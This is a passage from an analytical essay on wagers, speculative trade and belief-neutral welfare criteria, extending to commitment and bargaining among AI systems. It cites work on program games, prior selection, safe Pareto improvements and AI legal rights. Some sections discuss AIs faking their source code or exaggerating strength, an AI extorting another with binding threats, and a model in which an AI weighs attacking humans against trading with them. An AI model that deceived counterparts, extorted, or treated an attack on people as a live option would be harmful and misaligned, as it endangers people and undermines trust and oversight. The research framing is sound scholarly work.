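A and B could guarantee each other a minimum. In their single dispute over 100, they would do this by betting only part of the resource on the harvest. Raising the minimum for both by one unit lowers their joint expected gain by one unit. Both still prefer the agreement to fighting when the minimum is 15, but A would rather fight when it is 20.

In *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, Beker and Espino (2015) model an agreement that gives each party, at every date, at least what it would get by walking away. The weights still move, but nobody's consumption falls towards zero. A and B can't use this solution after an ordinary harvest, because walking away means fighting, and they would still value a fight at 70 and 60.

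Another option is to make the weights change more slowly. Blume and colleagues distinguish two restrictions on financial markets: a borrowing limit caps how much a trader can lose, while a transaction cost only slows the losses. A joint agent could slow the change in weights by multiplying each party's weight by the square root of the probability that party gave to the observed outcome. Eight good harvests in ten years would then leave A with 14 times B's weight, instead of 209 times.

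In the first year, the slower square-root rule keeps about three-quarters of the gain that the full rule offers over an equal split, which would give each party 50% of the income. Under the full rule, A values its uncertain share as much as a certain 57.4% of the income, and B values its own at 56.8%. Under the square-root rule, the figures are 55.3% and 55.4%. In later years, the square-root rule also leaves more for a party that has fallen behind than the full rule would, and less for the one that forecast better.

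The parties could also exclude some questions, so that the agent uses what it learns about them but never changes the weights in response. Alice and Bob each lose 7 if they exclude the colour of the cake. The parties need a way to decide what to exclude, and *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) offers a test. A change passes if everyone prefers it and would still prefer it under at least one shared belief. A bet between two people on the price of oil fails, because no shared belief would make both want it. An inventor's sale of half of a risky start-up to an investor can pass, even if the two disagree about the chance of success, because the investor is better able to bear the risk.

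Choosing the cake bet over an even split fails this test, since Alice would prefer the bet only if she thought red more than 2/3 likely, and Bob only if he thought it less than 1/3 likely. But a bet on the harvest passes when the alternative is a fight. If A and B both thought that a good harvest and a victory for A each had a 50% chance, the bet would be worth 50 to each of them and the fight only 40. So a rule against pure betting could still allow wagers that prevent a fight.

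### Agents with beliefs of their own

A joint agent may know more than its owners. If the robot knows that red and green cakes are equally common, it knows that the bet will give Alice and Bob 15 each on average, while splitting would give them 20 each. For this reason, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) criticises relying on the owners' own probabilities and suggests trying to unify those probabilities first.

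Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would have the planner average the parties' beliefs as well as their utilities. In their example, two gentlemen agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning. Both prefer the duel only because their beliefs contradict each other, and the paper argues that society need not endorse a unanimous choice made for such reasons. It therefore requires the planner to respect unanimity only about options whose odds everyone agrees on. Under that condition, the planner's beliefs must be a weighted combination of the individuals' beliefs, and its utility a weighted combination of theirs.

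Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, describes the older result that, when beliefs differ, a planner with a single prior and a single utility function can follow every unanimous preference only by making one party a dictator. Critch and Russell's agent avoids this because the utility it pursues depends on what it has observed.

Recent papers examine whether vaguer beliefs would help. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) considers people who each hold a set of probabilities, and finds that the planner's beliefs must lie where some of these sets overlap. Nakamura, in a paper revised in February 2026, shows that overlap isn't enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. For example, the planner still has to ignore either A or B if A considers anything from 40% to 90% possible but finds 60% most plausible,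 while B considers 30% to 80% possible and finds 59% most plausible.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) starts from the idea that if two people with the same tastes both decline to endorse a reform, the planner should decline too, even if their probabilities differ. To do this in every case, the planner must consider every combination of their priors. The drawback of this caution is that the planner will often be unable to rank the options.

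If the planner averaged A's and B's beliefs with equal weights, it would assign A a 55% chance of winning the fight. It would then value the fight at 45 for A and 35 for B, and recommend some fixed share for A between 45 and 65, which both would reject.

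## Speculative trade and whether its gains are real

When A and B agree on a wager, each expects to profit from it. But they can't both be right about the odds, so at least one expects too much. The same problem arises in *speculative trade*, which happens only because the traders hold different beliefs. The no-trade theorems rule it out under a common prior, so economists who study it usually assume different priors.

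### Buying in order to resell

*Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) describes a stock that sells for more than anyone thinks its dividends are worth. The stock pays a dividend of either 1 or nothing each period. Two groups of investors have the same information but interpret it differently. After a period without a dividend, group 1 thinks the chance of one next period is 1/2, and group 2 thinks it is 1/3. After a period with a dividend, group 1 thinks the chance of another is 1/3, and group 2 thinks it is 3/4. Neither group minds risk, each could afford to buy all the stock, and both value a payment next period at three-quarters of the same payment now.

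| Latest dividend | Value of future income to group 1 | Value of future income to group 2 | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.45 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.91 | 2.08 |

Group 2 values the income more highly in both cases. If it owned the stock permanently, the price would be 1.45 after a period without a dividend and 1.91 after a period with one. At those prices, an investor in group 1 could buy the stock for 1.45 and sell it as soon as a dividend arrived. Group 2 would take the dividend as a sign of more to come and pay 1.91, which group 1 considers far too much. Group 1 estimates that this plan is worth 1.75, so its members bid the price up. Group 2 can then plan to sell to group 1 when the dividends stop, which raises what group 2 will pay. The bidding ends at 1.85 and 2.08, with each group paying extra for the chance to sell to people it thinks are wrong.

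The example depends on a ban on short selling, which means selling borrowed stock to profit if the price falls. Without the ban, each group could bet against the stock whenever it thought the other was paying too much. Since neither group minds risk or runs out of money, nothing would limit these bets. Harrison and Kreps expected real investors to stop once they had taken on enough risk to make them cautious. A and B are in a similar position, because each can take either side of a bet.

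### How much people want to bet

Suppose a trader expects to gain m on each unit of a bet, and the result for each unit has variance v. If the trader values a gamble at its average result minus θ/2 times its variance, where θ measures dislike of risk, a bet of x units is worth

mx − ½θvx².

The expected gain grows in proportion to the size of the bet, but the penalty for risk grows with the square of that size. The best size is therefore x = m ÷ (θv). A trader who disagrees twice as strongly with the market price bets twice as much, and one who is twice as risk-averse bets half as much.

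New financial assets give people more ways to insure, so economists traditionally expected them to make people safer. Simsek (2013), in *Speculation and Risk Sharing with New Financial Assets*, showed that they also give people more ways to bet. He divided the risk that traders carry into the part that would remain if they all agreed and the part that comes from betting on their disagreements. New assets never increase the first part or reduce the second, and total risk rises if people disagree enough.

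This happens even when everyone agrees about the new asset. In an example from Simsek's 2012 draft, two traders disagree about the Swiss franc but agree about the euro. The two currencies tend to move together, so anyone who bets on the franc also takes on risk from the euro, which discourages large bets. If the traders can also trade euros, they can cancel that risk and bet on the franc alone. In the draft's two-trader model, if the two sources of risk are equally large, the second asset doubles each trader's bet and the variance of their wealth.

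Stefano Athanasoulis and Robert Shiller calculated that assets linked to national incomes would greatly benefit the G7 countries by letting people share risks. Simsek used their data and found that these assets would instead make people's consumption riskier if people disagreed modestly about economic growth, even if they disagreed much less than professional forecasters do. People in rich countries have little income risk to share, but they are willing to take on more risk than that to profit from their opinions.

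A and B could make betting safer by spreading a fixed stake over 100 unrelated events, but the formula above implies that they would want to increase the total stake. If all 100 events were equally attractive, they would bet as much on each as they would have bet on one alone, and the total variance would be 100 times that of a single bet.

### Whether money moves to better forecasters

Speculation might still be useful in the long run if it moves money to people with accurate beliefs. Suppose A and B each have 50 to bet on the harvest, and each one's utility is the logarithm of its wealth. Each does best to divide its money between the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, so A puts 40 on a good harvest and 10 on a bad one, while B puts 15 on a good harvest and 35 on a bad one. They then split the combined 100 in proportion to what each staked on the actual outcome.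 After a good harvest, A gets 40/55 of it, or about 73, and B gets about 27.

These shares follow Bayes' rule. An observer who started by giving A and B equal chances of being right would, after a good harvest, give A a chance of

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) proves this for any number of traders who bet this way. A joint agent that changed A's and B's weights according to their forecasts would give them the same shares. The market price also matches the observer's forecast. A claim that pays 100 if the harvest is good costs 55 at first, the average of the two forecasts. After one good harvest, the same claim on the next harvest costs 66, because A now has more money to bet on its forecast.

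In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) show that if one such trader knows the true probabilities, its share of the wealth approaches 100% and prices approach those probabilities. Sandroni (2000) had already found that accurate traders win in the long run even without logarithmic utility, provided that all traders are equally patient and markets are complete (traders can bet on every event that matters). In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) proved that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, who keeps a share depends only on traders' patience and beliefs, and not on their attitudes to risk.

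For events that repeat independently, Blume and Easley give each trader a score,

ln(patience) − D.

Patience is the weight a trader gives to next year's utility relative to this year's. D is the average of ln(true probability ÷ believed probability) over the possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities, so it is zero for a perfect forecaster. Any trader whose score is below the highest eventually loses everything. The proof assumes that total resources stay within fixed limits, and the result can fail if they grow too quickly.

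If the true chance of a good harvest is 60%, D is about 0.105 for A and 0.192 for B. A will take over if the two are equally patient. But if A's patience is 0.88 and B's is 0.97, B has the higher score and will take over despite its worse forecasts, because it saves more.

The price can also become less accurate as the better forecaster gains wealth. With equal wealth, A's and B's errors nearly cancel, and the price implies a 55% chance of a good harvest, close to the true 60%. Once A has all the money, the price implies 80%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that a market that selects the single most accurate trader loses the benefit of averaging opposite errors.

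Blume and Easley also found that selection can fail in incomplete markets. If people can save but can't bet on the harvest, for example, someone who wrongly expects a famine may save more than a better forecaster and end up richer.

Market selection is little help with a single dispute. If the true chance of a good harvest is 30%, B's forecast is perfect, but B still loses the bet three times in ten. Even where selection works, it doesn't settle whether betting was good for the traders who agreed to every bet and lost everything.

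### Agreeing for contradictory reasons

Economists usually approve of a trade that everyone involved wants. Gilboa and colleagues compare two trades with the same mathematics to show why the case for approval is weaker for bets. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One values an apple as much as two bananas and the other values a banana as much as two apples, so they swap. In the second, two people each have a dollar and disagree about whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One puts the chance at 2/3 and the other at 1/3, so they bet their dollars. The fruit traders differ only in taste, but the bettors can't both be right about oil. Mongin (1997) called this *spurious unanimity*, in which people agree on what to do for reasons that contradict each other.

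The no-betting criterion guards against this by requiring a shared belief under which everyone would still prefer the change. Checking whether such a belief exists doesn't require knowing what the traders actually believe. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator asking a pension fund and an investment bank to produce such a belief before a large trade. They also prove that if people make a trade that no shared belief supports, a bookmaker who sees it can exploit them. The bookmaker could design another bet that would attract them even if they started with no risk, and could keep a fee whatever happened.

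Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, propose a criterion under which a bet can also be judged inefficient. In their example, two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, bet $100 on whether a pillow had a natural filling. Joe thought there was a 90% chance that it did, and Bob thought there was a 10% chance. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and they agreed that the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each expected to make 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35, but together they would lose $50 whoever won.

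The *belief-neutral* criterion evaluates the bet for both men using the same belief, and repeats this for Joe's belief, Bob's belief and every weighted average of the two. Under each of these beliefs, the bet reduces the men's combined money by $50.

A second version avoids adding one person's gains to another's losses. An outcome is inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody. If Joe's belief is correct, the bet transfers an average of $80 from Bob to Joe. Bob could give Joe $80 without betting, and both would do better because they would save the pillow. If Bob's belief is correct, Joe could give Bob $80 instead.

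The no-betting criterion doesn't rank the pillow bet above leaving the pillow alone, but it doesn't rank it below either, because both men would rather bet. The belief-neutral criterion does rank the bet below, but it can't settle every case. If Bob had thought the filling was poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100, the bet would be wasteful by Joe's belief and worthwhile by Bob's. Brunnermeier and colleagues would then leave the market alone.

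They assume that the planner knows someone's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and they don't consider disagreements that come from different priors. To apply their criterion to A and B, we must therefore also judge that a planner may disregard a party's prior just as it would a mistake.

### The case for respecting people's own beliefs

Many people would reject that judgement, because the planner doesn't know what is in the pillow either and would be overruling two adults who agreed to the bet. Joe and Bob might also have enjoyed the bet enough to justify the cost of a pillow, though Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that a planner could ask them whether they did.

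A more theoretical defence starts from Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice, which derives both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their preferences. On one reading, the probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of those preferences and have no meaning outside it. A difference in probabilities is then no more suspicious than a difference in taste, and the bet on oil is as good as the exchange of fruit. Treating priors as degrees of caring leads to the same conclusion.

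Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent but don't share it, because people ask experts how likely something is but don't consult one to find out whether they like bananas. Much the same reason counted against degrees of caring. Even if Gilboa and colleagues are right, that doesn't show that anyone else is entitled to stop the bet.

Spier and Prescott suggest a way to justify evaluating everyone by one belief without relying on a planner's authority. People who had to choose a standard before they formed their beliefs would choose this one, because they wouldn't yet know which side of a bet they would favour but would know that destroying a pillow helps nobody.

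The case for respecting beliefs is also weaker when people bet what belongs to others. Gilboa and colleagues can imagine a defense of an individual's right to bet on a mistaken belief, but not of a pension fund's right to bet its members' savings on one. A government that stakes a province on its own forecast is in much the same position, since the people who live there may not share its optimism.

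### Judging a wager that replaces a fight

A fight between A and B resembles cutting open the pillow, because it settles their disagreement by destroying 20 of what they value. The harvest contract instead gives A 91 after a good harvest and 11 after a bad one, and we assume for now that both sides will honour it. The table shows what each side would get on average under three beliefs. Each belief makes a good harvest as likely as a victory for A.

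| Belief | A, fight | A, wager | B, fight | B, wager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's (80%) | 70 | 75 | 10 | 25 |
| Even odds (50%) | 40 | 51 | 40 | 49 |
| B's (30%) | 20 | 35 | 60 | 65 |

Both sides do better with the wager in every row, and under every other belief between A's and B's. The wager therefore passes the no-betting test, which needs only one such belief, and is better than the fight by the belief-neutral criterion. It also passes a stricter test from *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014), which requires everyone to prefer the change under each person's belief. Blume and colleagues would judge an arrangement by the worst-off party under the least favourable belief, and by that standard the wager raises the result from 10 to 25.

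The wager does so well because it leaves 100 to divide instead of 80, whoever is right. Under any single belief, then, A's and B's gains add up to 20. A expects to gain 5, so by A's own beliefs B gains 15, even though A thinks B is wrong about the harvest. Under their separate beliefs, A expects to end up with 75 and B with 65. These expectations add up to 40 more than the 100 available, but without that excess A and B would not both accept the wager.

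A fixed division would save the same 20 with less risk. So if A and B dislike risk, a planner who followed the belief-neutral criterion and could enforce a division would choose one over the wager. The no-betting criterion does not support imposing an even split, because A and B would both rather fight than accept it. If nobody can impose a division, the choice is between the wager and the fight.

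### When a bet makes things worse

The saving exists only if A and B would otherwise have fought. If their optimism was mild enough that they would have settled on a fixed division, a bet would only add risk. A bet on the fight itself is worse, and so are high-low agreements that lead litigants to go to trial when they would otherwise have settled. Those trials are worthwhile by the litigants' own beliefs, but Spier and Prescott count them as a loss when they evaluate both sides by a single belief.

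A and B might also bet more than the disputed resource. Suppose A gets 145 after a good harvest, and after a bad one gives B the whole resource plus another 55. By their own beliefs, A now expects 105 and B expects 95, so each expects 35 more than from fighting. But peace saves only 20 in total, so each must think the other would do 15 better by fighting. The larger bet therefore fails the test proposed by Gayer and colleagues. If A and B share the expected gain equally, a bet fails this test once A's payoffs after a good and a bad harvest differ by more than 140.

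The enlarged bet still passes the no-betting test when the alternative is a fight. With even odds on both the harvest and the fight, A would get 45 on average and B would get 55, compared with 40 each from fighting. Avoiding the fight saves enough to leave both better off despite the extra gamble, so we have to compare the enlarged bet with the original one to detect the gamble. Enlarging the bet gives A 54 more after a good harvest and 66 less after a bad one, and does the opposite for B, so no shared belief could make both want the change.

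If A and B don't mind risk, this extra gamble only moves resources between them, and they still have 100 in total. If they do mind risk, a large enough bet can be worse than a fight. Suppose each values a gamble at its average result minus 0.0025 times its variance, so that an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth about 44. Let S be the difference between A's payoffs after a good and a bad harvest, and let q be the probability of a good harvest and also of a victory for A. If the harvest doesn't affect them in other ways, the wager is worth more than the fight to the two of them together when

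0.005 × q(1 − q) × (S² − 100²) < 20.

The wager adds no risk if S is at most 100. For every belief between A's and B's, the wager is better when S is below about 161, and the fight is better when S is above about 187. When S is between 161 and 187, the better option depends on the belief, so the belief-neutral criterion doesn't rank the two.

Left to themselves, A and B would set S at about 270, making the bet worse than a fight when judged by any belief between theirs. But they would both prefer betting to fighting once S reached about 45, provided the rest was suitably divided. An outsider could therefore limit the bet to the disputed resource and still leave enough at stake for A and B to avoid the fight.

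## Wagers and commitments between AI systems

The forum participant who proposed settling a war by simulation also argued that sufficiently rational AIs would never fight. The participant reasoned that war wastes resources and that two agents choose it only because they disagree about who would win, so at least one of them must hold a wrong belief that harms it. Rational AIs would instead agree on the likely outcome and divide the resources in that proportion.

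Rationality alone would not make A and B agree, because they have different priors and no more information to share. The participant suggested treating different priors as degrees of caring, but that doesn't change how much a fight is worth to either of them.

Most of the replies concerned other causes of war. One person cited Fearon and pointed out that an AI has reason to exaggerate its strength if this would get it a larger share. Another argued that an AI could fake its source code, or any other proof of its intentions, and that more advanced AIs would be better at it. A third thought communication would not be enough without commitments that each side could verify. In a market, enforced property rights take the place of such commitments. Without either, each side has to assume that the other will take advantage of it.

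The participant answered that sufficiently rational agents should be able to commit themselves, and thought they could also find a way to share all their information. This makes the claim easier to defend, but only by defining "rational" agents as ones that can solve Fearon's problems. This leaves open which of these abilities real AI systems might have, and whether those abilities would help agents with different priors.

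### Priors that nobody coordinated

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) considers two developers who have agreed on what a fair outcome is. Each deploys an AI to pursue that outcome and to punish the other's AI for departing from it. The AIs may still misjudge each other, because the developers never agreed on how the AIs should form beliefs. Clifton calls this the *prior selection problem*. Many priors are reasonable, and a neural network's "beliefs" may be a complicated property of the network that nobody chose.

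In his example, one AI, the Threatener, demands 30 from another, the Target, and threatens to inflict a loss of 100 if it refuses. Only some AIs can bind themselves to carry out such a threat. The Target can't see whether the Threatener is one of them, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. The Target therefore expects to lose 20 by refusing and 30 by giving in, so it refuses.

The Threatener can in fact bind itself. It assumes the Target shares its prior, which gives a 50% chance that an AI in its position could do so. If that were true, the Target would expect to lose 50 by refusing and would pay. The Threatener therefore binds itself, but the Target refuses, and the Threatener has to do damage that leaves both worse off.

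If both had used 20%, the Threatener would have foreseen the refusal and made no threat. If both had used 50%, the Target would have paid. A common prior would therefore have prevented the damage, but not necessarily the extortion. The Threatener would also have avoided the damage if it had known the Target's real estimate, but knowing the other side's estimate is not enough to settle the dispute between A and B.

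Clifton suggests that developers could agree in advance on how their AIs will form probabilities in the most dangerous situations. They might choose a formula that measures how well each possible probability fits the data both AIs have seen, and have both AIs adopt the probability that fits best. Averaging the AIs' reports would work worse, because the Target would report too low a probability to seem harder to threaten. One commenter asked why developers who could coordinate this closely wouldn't deploy a single AI. Another replied that agreeing on a few rules may take much less coordination than agreeing on everything the AIs will do.

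If their developers had given both A and B a 55% probability that A would win, any share for A between 45 and 65 would have suited both. But each percentage point added to that probability raises the range by one unit, so the developers could argue over the probability just as A and B argue over the resource. The developers might find it easier to agree, before the data arrive, on a formula for setting the probability. That agreement would be a wager if each developer expected the data to support its own view.

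### When behaviour does not settle the question

More data may not bring the AIs' beliefs together. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton gives an example based on the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a Responder part of a sum of money and neither gets anything if the Responder refuses. Suppose the sum is 100 and the Responder has always refused offers below 20. It might do so mainly because it dislikes unfair offers, or mainly because it wants a reputation for refusing them.

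In Clifton's fairness model, the Responder's dislike of unfair offers counts for 15 and its reputation counts for 5. In his reputation model, the numbers are reversed. Both models predict that the Responder will refuse any offer below 20, so a Proposer who starts out 90% confident in the reputation model will still be 90% confident after watching a million games.

If this Proposer plays the Responder once and both know there will be no later games, reputation no longer matters. The Responder will then accept anything above 15 if the fairness model is right and anything above 5 if the reputation model is right. An offer just above 15 will be accepted in either case and leaves the Proposer with about 85. An offer just above 5 has a 90% chance of leaving it with about 95, for an expected payoff of about 85.5. The Proposer therefore makes the lower offer, and both get nothing if the fairness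 model is right.

Clifton says he chose the prior to produce this failure, and a Proposer less than about 89% confident in the reputation model would have made the safe offer. A different kind of evidence, such as the results of a series of anonymous one-off games, could also distinguish the models. But an agent that benefits from its reputation for toughness has reason to avoid such tests.

This disagreement differs from the one in Smith and Stam's model, where each battle brings the two sides' beliefs closer together. It also limits what agents can bet on. Two observers who favour different models of the Responder can't bet on how it will play in repeated games, because both models make the same predictions about those games. AI systems that had only traded with each other might be in this position. They could have a long shared record and still disagree about how one of them would behave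 in a war.

### Programs that read each other's code

AI systems may eventually be able to examine each other's code as well as each other's behaviour. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program.

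The program is fragile, since it defects against any program that differs from it by even one character. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on a more flexible program that Caspar Oesterheld published in 2019. Oesterheld's program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. The small probability stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

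Programs like these can remove a commitment problem. The harvest contract failed without a court because the loser would rather fight than pay. If a program controlled each side's army, and the other side could verify that the program would pay, the contract would no longer have to be self-enforcing. A and B could then sign it while still disagreeing about the fight.

This assumes that the code B reads is the code that will run, that it controls A's army, and that A can't replace it after seeing the harvest. One of the practical obstacles DiGiovanni and Clifton list is proving that shared code governs an agent's behaviour.

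Even perfectly readable programs can fail if the players have different beliefs about which programs they will face. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants must arrange a meeting. Suppose a morning meeting is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, an afternoon meeting is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and an evening meeting is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, there is no meeting and both people get nothing.

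Alice thinks Bob's program will probably insist on the afternoon but give in to a program that always chooses the morning, so she submits one that always chooses the morning. Bob thinks the same about Alice's program, with the times swapped, so he submits one that always chooses the afternoon. Each program can read the other's code, but neither changes its choice in response, so Alice and Bob never meet.

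Commitments can also go wrong because of their timing. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes how two AIs might each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either could check what the other had done. Each could instead promise to withdraw its demand if the two demands clashed, but an opponent who knew this would have a reason to demand more.

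### Revealing a secret only on certain terms

DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that can choose whether to show each other private information based on what the other has committed to do. In their example, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar, a country could prove its strength, but doing so would reveal a weakness.

Suppose B has a 70% chance of winning a war, but A thinks B is probably weak and offers it only 20. B could let A's inspectors assess its army, but they would also find a weak point that A could then attack whether or not there was a war, reducing B's payoff by 15. Without an inspection, B expects 60 from fighting. After an inspection, it would expect 45, whether it fought or accepted the 60 that A would offer a strong opponent. B therefore refuses the inspection and fights, and A expects only 20 from the war.

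B could solve this with a program that reveals its information only to a program committed to offering a strong opponent 65 and not exploiting the weak point. B would get 65 and A would keep 35, so both would do better than by fighting. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such programs, agents can achieve any efficient outcome in equilibrium as long as the outcome gives each agent at least what that agent could secure if the others punished it. Without this kind of disclosure, an agreement would also have to give each agent a reason to report its private information honestly, which can rule out every efficient outcome.

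An agent that shows its program to another agent may reveal its secret before the other has committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest using a secure box to prevent this. Each AI puts a copy of itself inside, and the copies can inspect each other completely but can report only what the agreed programs allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Cryptographic methods for computing with secret data might serve the same purpose. The AIs would still have to trust the box and know that each copy was genuine.

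DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that their model requires transparency and commitment abilities that neither AI systems nor human institutions had. They also doubted that AIs trained by different developers could understand commitments hidden in each other's neural networks unless the developers coordinated. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk is still looking for methods that work when AIs can't check exactly how another AI's program would have responded to different commitments.

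Conditional disclosure deals with private information and the problem of promising not to misuse it. It doesn't remove a difference in priors, and DiGiovanni and Clifton's model assumes a common prior.

The box could still help A and B to bet if it could read an AI's prior, because neither side could then exaggerate its confidence to get a larger side payment. The Threatener would have learned that the Target's estimate was 20%, and Alice could not have lied about the colour of the cake to the robot she shared with Bob. All this requires an AI to have a prior that someone can find by inspecting it, and a neural network may not have one.

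### Replacing a harmful conflict with a harmless one

Some proposals let agents keep their different beliefs and are meant to make the resulting conflict less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a commission that decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one. If both also demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

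The two parliaments could instead order their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. Each order applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. The commissions face the same choice as before under different names, so they should choose in the same way. Whenever they would have fought a war, they now have a clash that does no damage.

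Neither parliament needs to estimate how likely war was or which side would have backed down. The method therefore works even if the two sides keep their private information and different beliefs. It requires commitment, because each side's orders must be binding and visible to the other side. It also assumes that the commissions would treat the two situations alike.

A similar method could protect the Target from the damage in Clifton's example. Its developer could give it a *surrogate goal*, making it care slightly more about some worthless object than about what the developer values. The Threatener would then do better to threaten the object. If the Threatener misjudged the Target's prior, it would destroy only that object.

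#### Safe improvements and wagers

A test that gives the winner everything is a safe improvement if it always picks the side that would have won the war, because the outcome is the same but neither side bears the cost of fighting. The harvest contract is only a wager, because a bad harvest leaves A with 11 when it might have won a war and kept 90. A test that sometimes picks the wrong side can also leave a party worse off than a war would have, so A and B must consider their beliefs before accepting it, as they must with the harvest contract.

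Making a conflict less damaging can also change how the two sides bargain. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and agree that each has an even chance of winning a war, but war would do 2 units of damage to A and 18 to B. B would give A up to 68 units to avoid a war, so A has a good chance of getting more than half. If a harmless simulation replaced the war, B would refuse to give A more than 50. A would therefore accept the simulation only if B had to keep bargaining as though it still faced 18 units of damage.

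Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found a way to keep the stakes the same by selling a bet to an outsider. In their example, two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3.

The players agree to write down their choices instead of acting on them, and commit to an outcome that gives them 6 in total whatever they write. They then divide the 6 so that each gets what the written choices would have given them. If both write "dare", they must instead give 24 to an outsider, which leaves each with −9, as in a real collision. Their incentives are unchanged, so they should write down what they would have done.

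The outsider pays for this right in advance. If it thinks each player has a one-in-six chance of writing "dare", it expects to receive 24 one time in 36, which is worth 2/3. The players split this payment, so each is better off by 1/3 whatever happens, and neither has to estimate any probabilities.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such a deal is available in almost any game where the players' total payoff can vary, as long as an outsider thinks the less valuable outcomes are possible. The players must not make other commitments before the sale, since they could raise the price by promising to play badly. The outsider must have no influence over the game, and the players should not learn the price until the game is over, because knowing the price might change what they expect of each other.

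A and B could sell a similar contract. They would hold the test instead of fighting, but each would still pay an outsider the 10 it would have lost in a war. An outsider who was sure they would otherwise fight would pay up to 20 in advance for this contract. At that price, A and B would keep the whole saving from peace and have no reason to bargain more aggressively than before.

#### Choosing an improvement

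Agents may also disagree about which safe improvement to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games, 50,000 of each size, and found that letting the players pay each other made safe improvements much more common. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose between improvements, because they can shift the gains from one player to the other. Real disputes may not closely resemble games with random payoffs, so these results are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how often they would prevent a conflict.

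DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial solution using programs that renegotiate. If the players' original programs would clash, each program proposes a set of outcomes that would be better for both players, and the programs choose an outcome that appears in both sets. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, both are willing to use programs that together guarantee each player at least what they would get in the efficient outcome that is worst for them. For Alice and Bob this is 1 each, so their assistants could agree to meet in the evening.

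The same guarantee is worth little to A and B. Giving the whole resource to either side is efficient, so the worst efficient outcome for each is to get nothing. The guarantee would keep the loser of a war from ending up with −10, but it is far below the 70 that A expects from fighting. The theorem also assumes that the players know the value of every outcome and are uncertain only about each other's programs, whereas A and B disagree about the value of fighting.

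The theorem assumes that an agent won't bargain harder against another just because the other is willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 agenda includes examining how robust this assumption is. The Center also says that one of the published programs needs reworking because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which encourages the other side to demand more.

The field is still small. The Center on Long-Term Risk puts the work on safe improvements at about two and a half full-time positions. In February it held a workshop on how AI companies could make these methods more likely to be used, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). One worry is that companies will rule them out by accident. For example, a rule that an AI must never change its goals without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach anyone.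 *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out plans for testing whether current models would make this kind of mistake.

### Contract and property rights for AI systems

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a more familiar way to make commitments, which is to give AI systems enforceable rights to make contracts and own property. They argue that these rights could make trade better than conflict for both people and AI systems.

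Enforcement can determine whether an AI does better by trading with people or attacking them. Suppose an AI could gain 40 by attacking now, or earn 10 a year by trading. If it values each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's, permanent trade is worth 100 to it. But if it thinks there is a 50% chance each year that people will stop paying it for good, trade is worth only about 18, and it does better to attack. A court that made people keep their promises to the AI could therefore protect them from it.

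The main objection is that a court can do this only while it has power over both sides. People who expected the AI to become strong enough to ignore the court might act against the AI while they still could, as B did when it expected A to grow stronger. Trade could hasten this by making the AI richer. The AI would have a similar worry about people, who could change the law and take away its rights.

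Legal rights for AI systems would deal with a commitment problem only as long as both people and AI systems had reason to obey the courts. They would also let the two sides bet on their disagreements, since an AI that can't own anything has nothing to stake, but they wouldn't reveal either side's secrets or give both sides the same priors.

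## Experiments with AI negotiators

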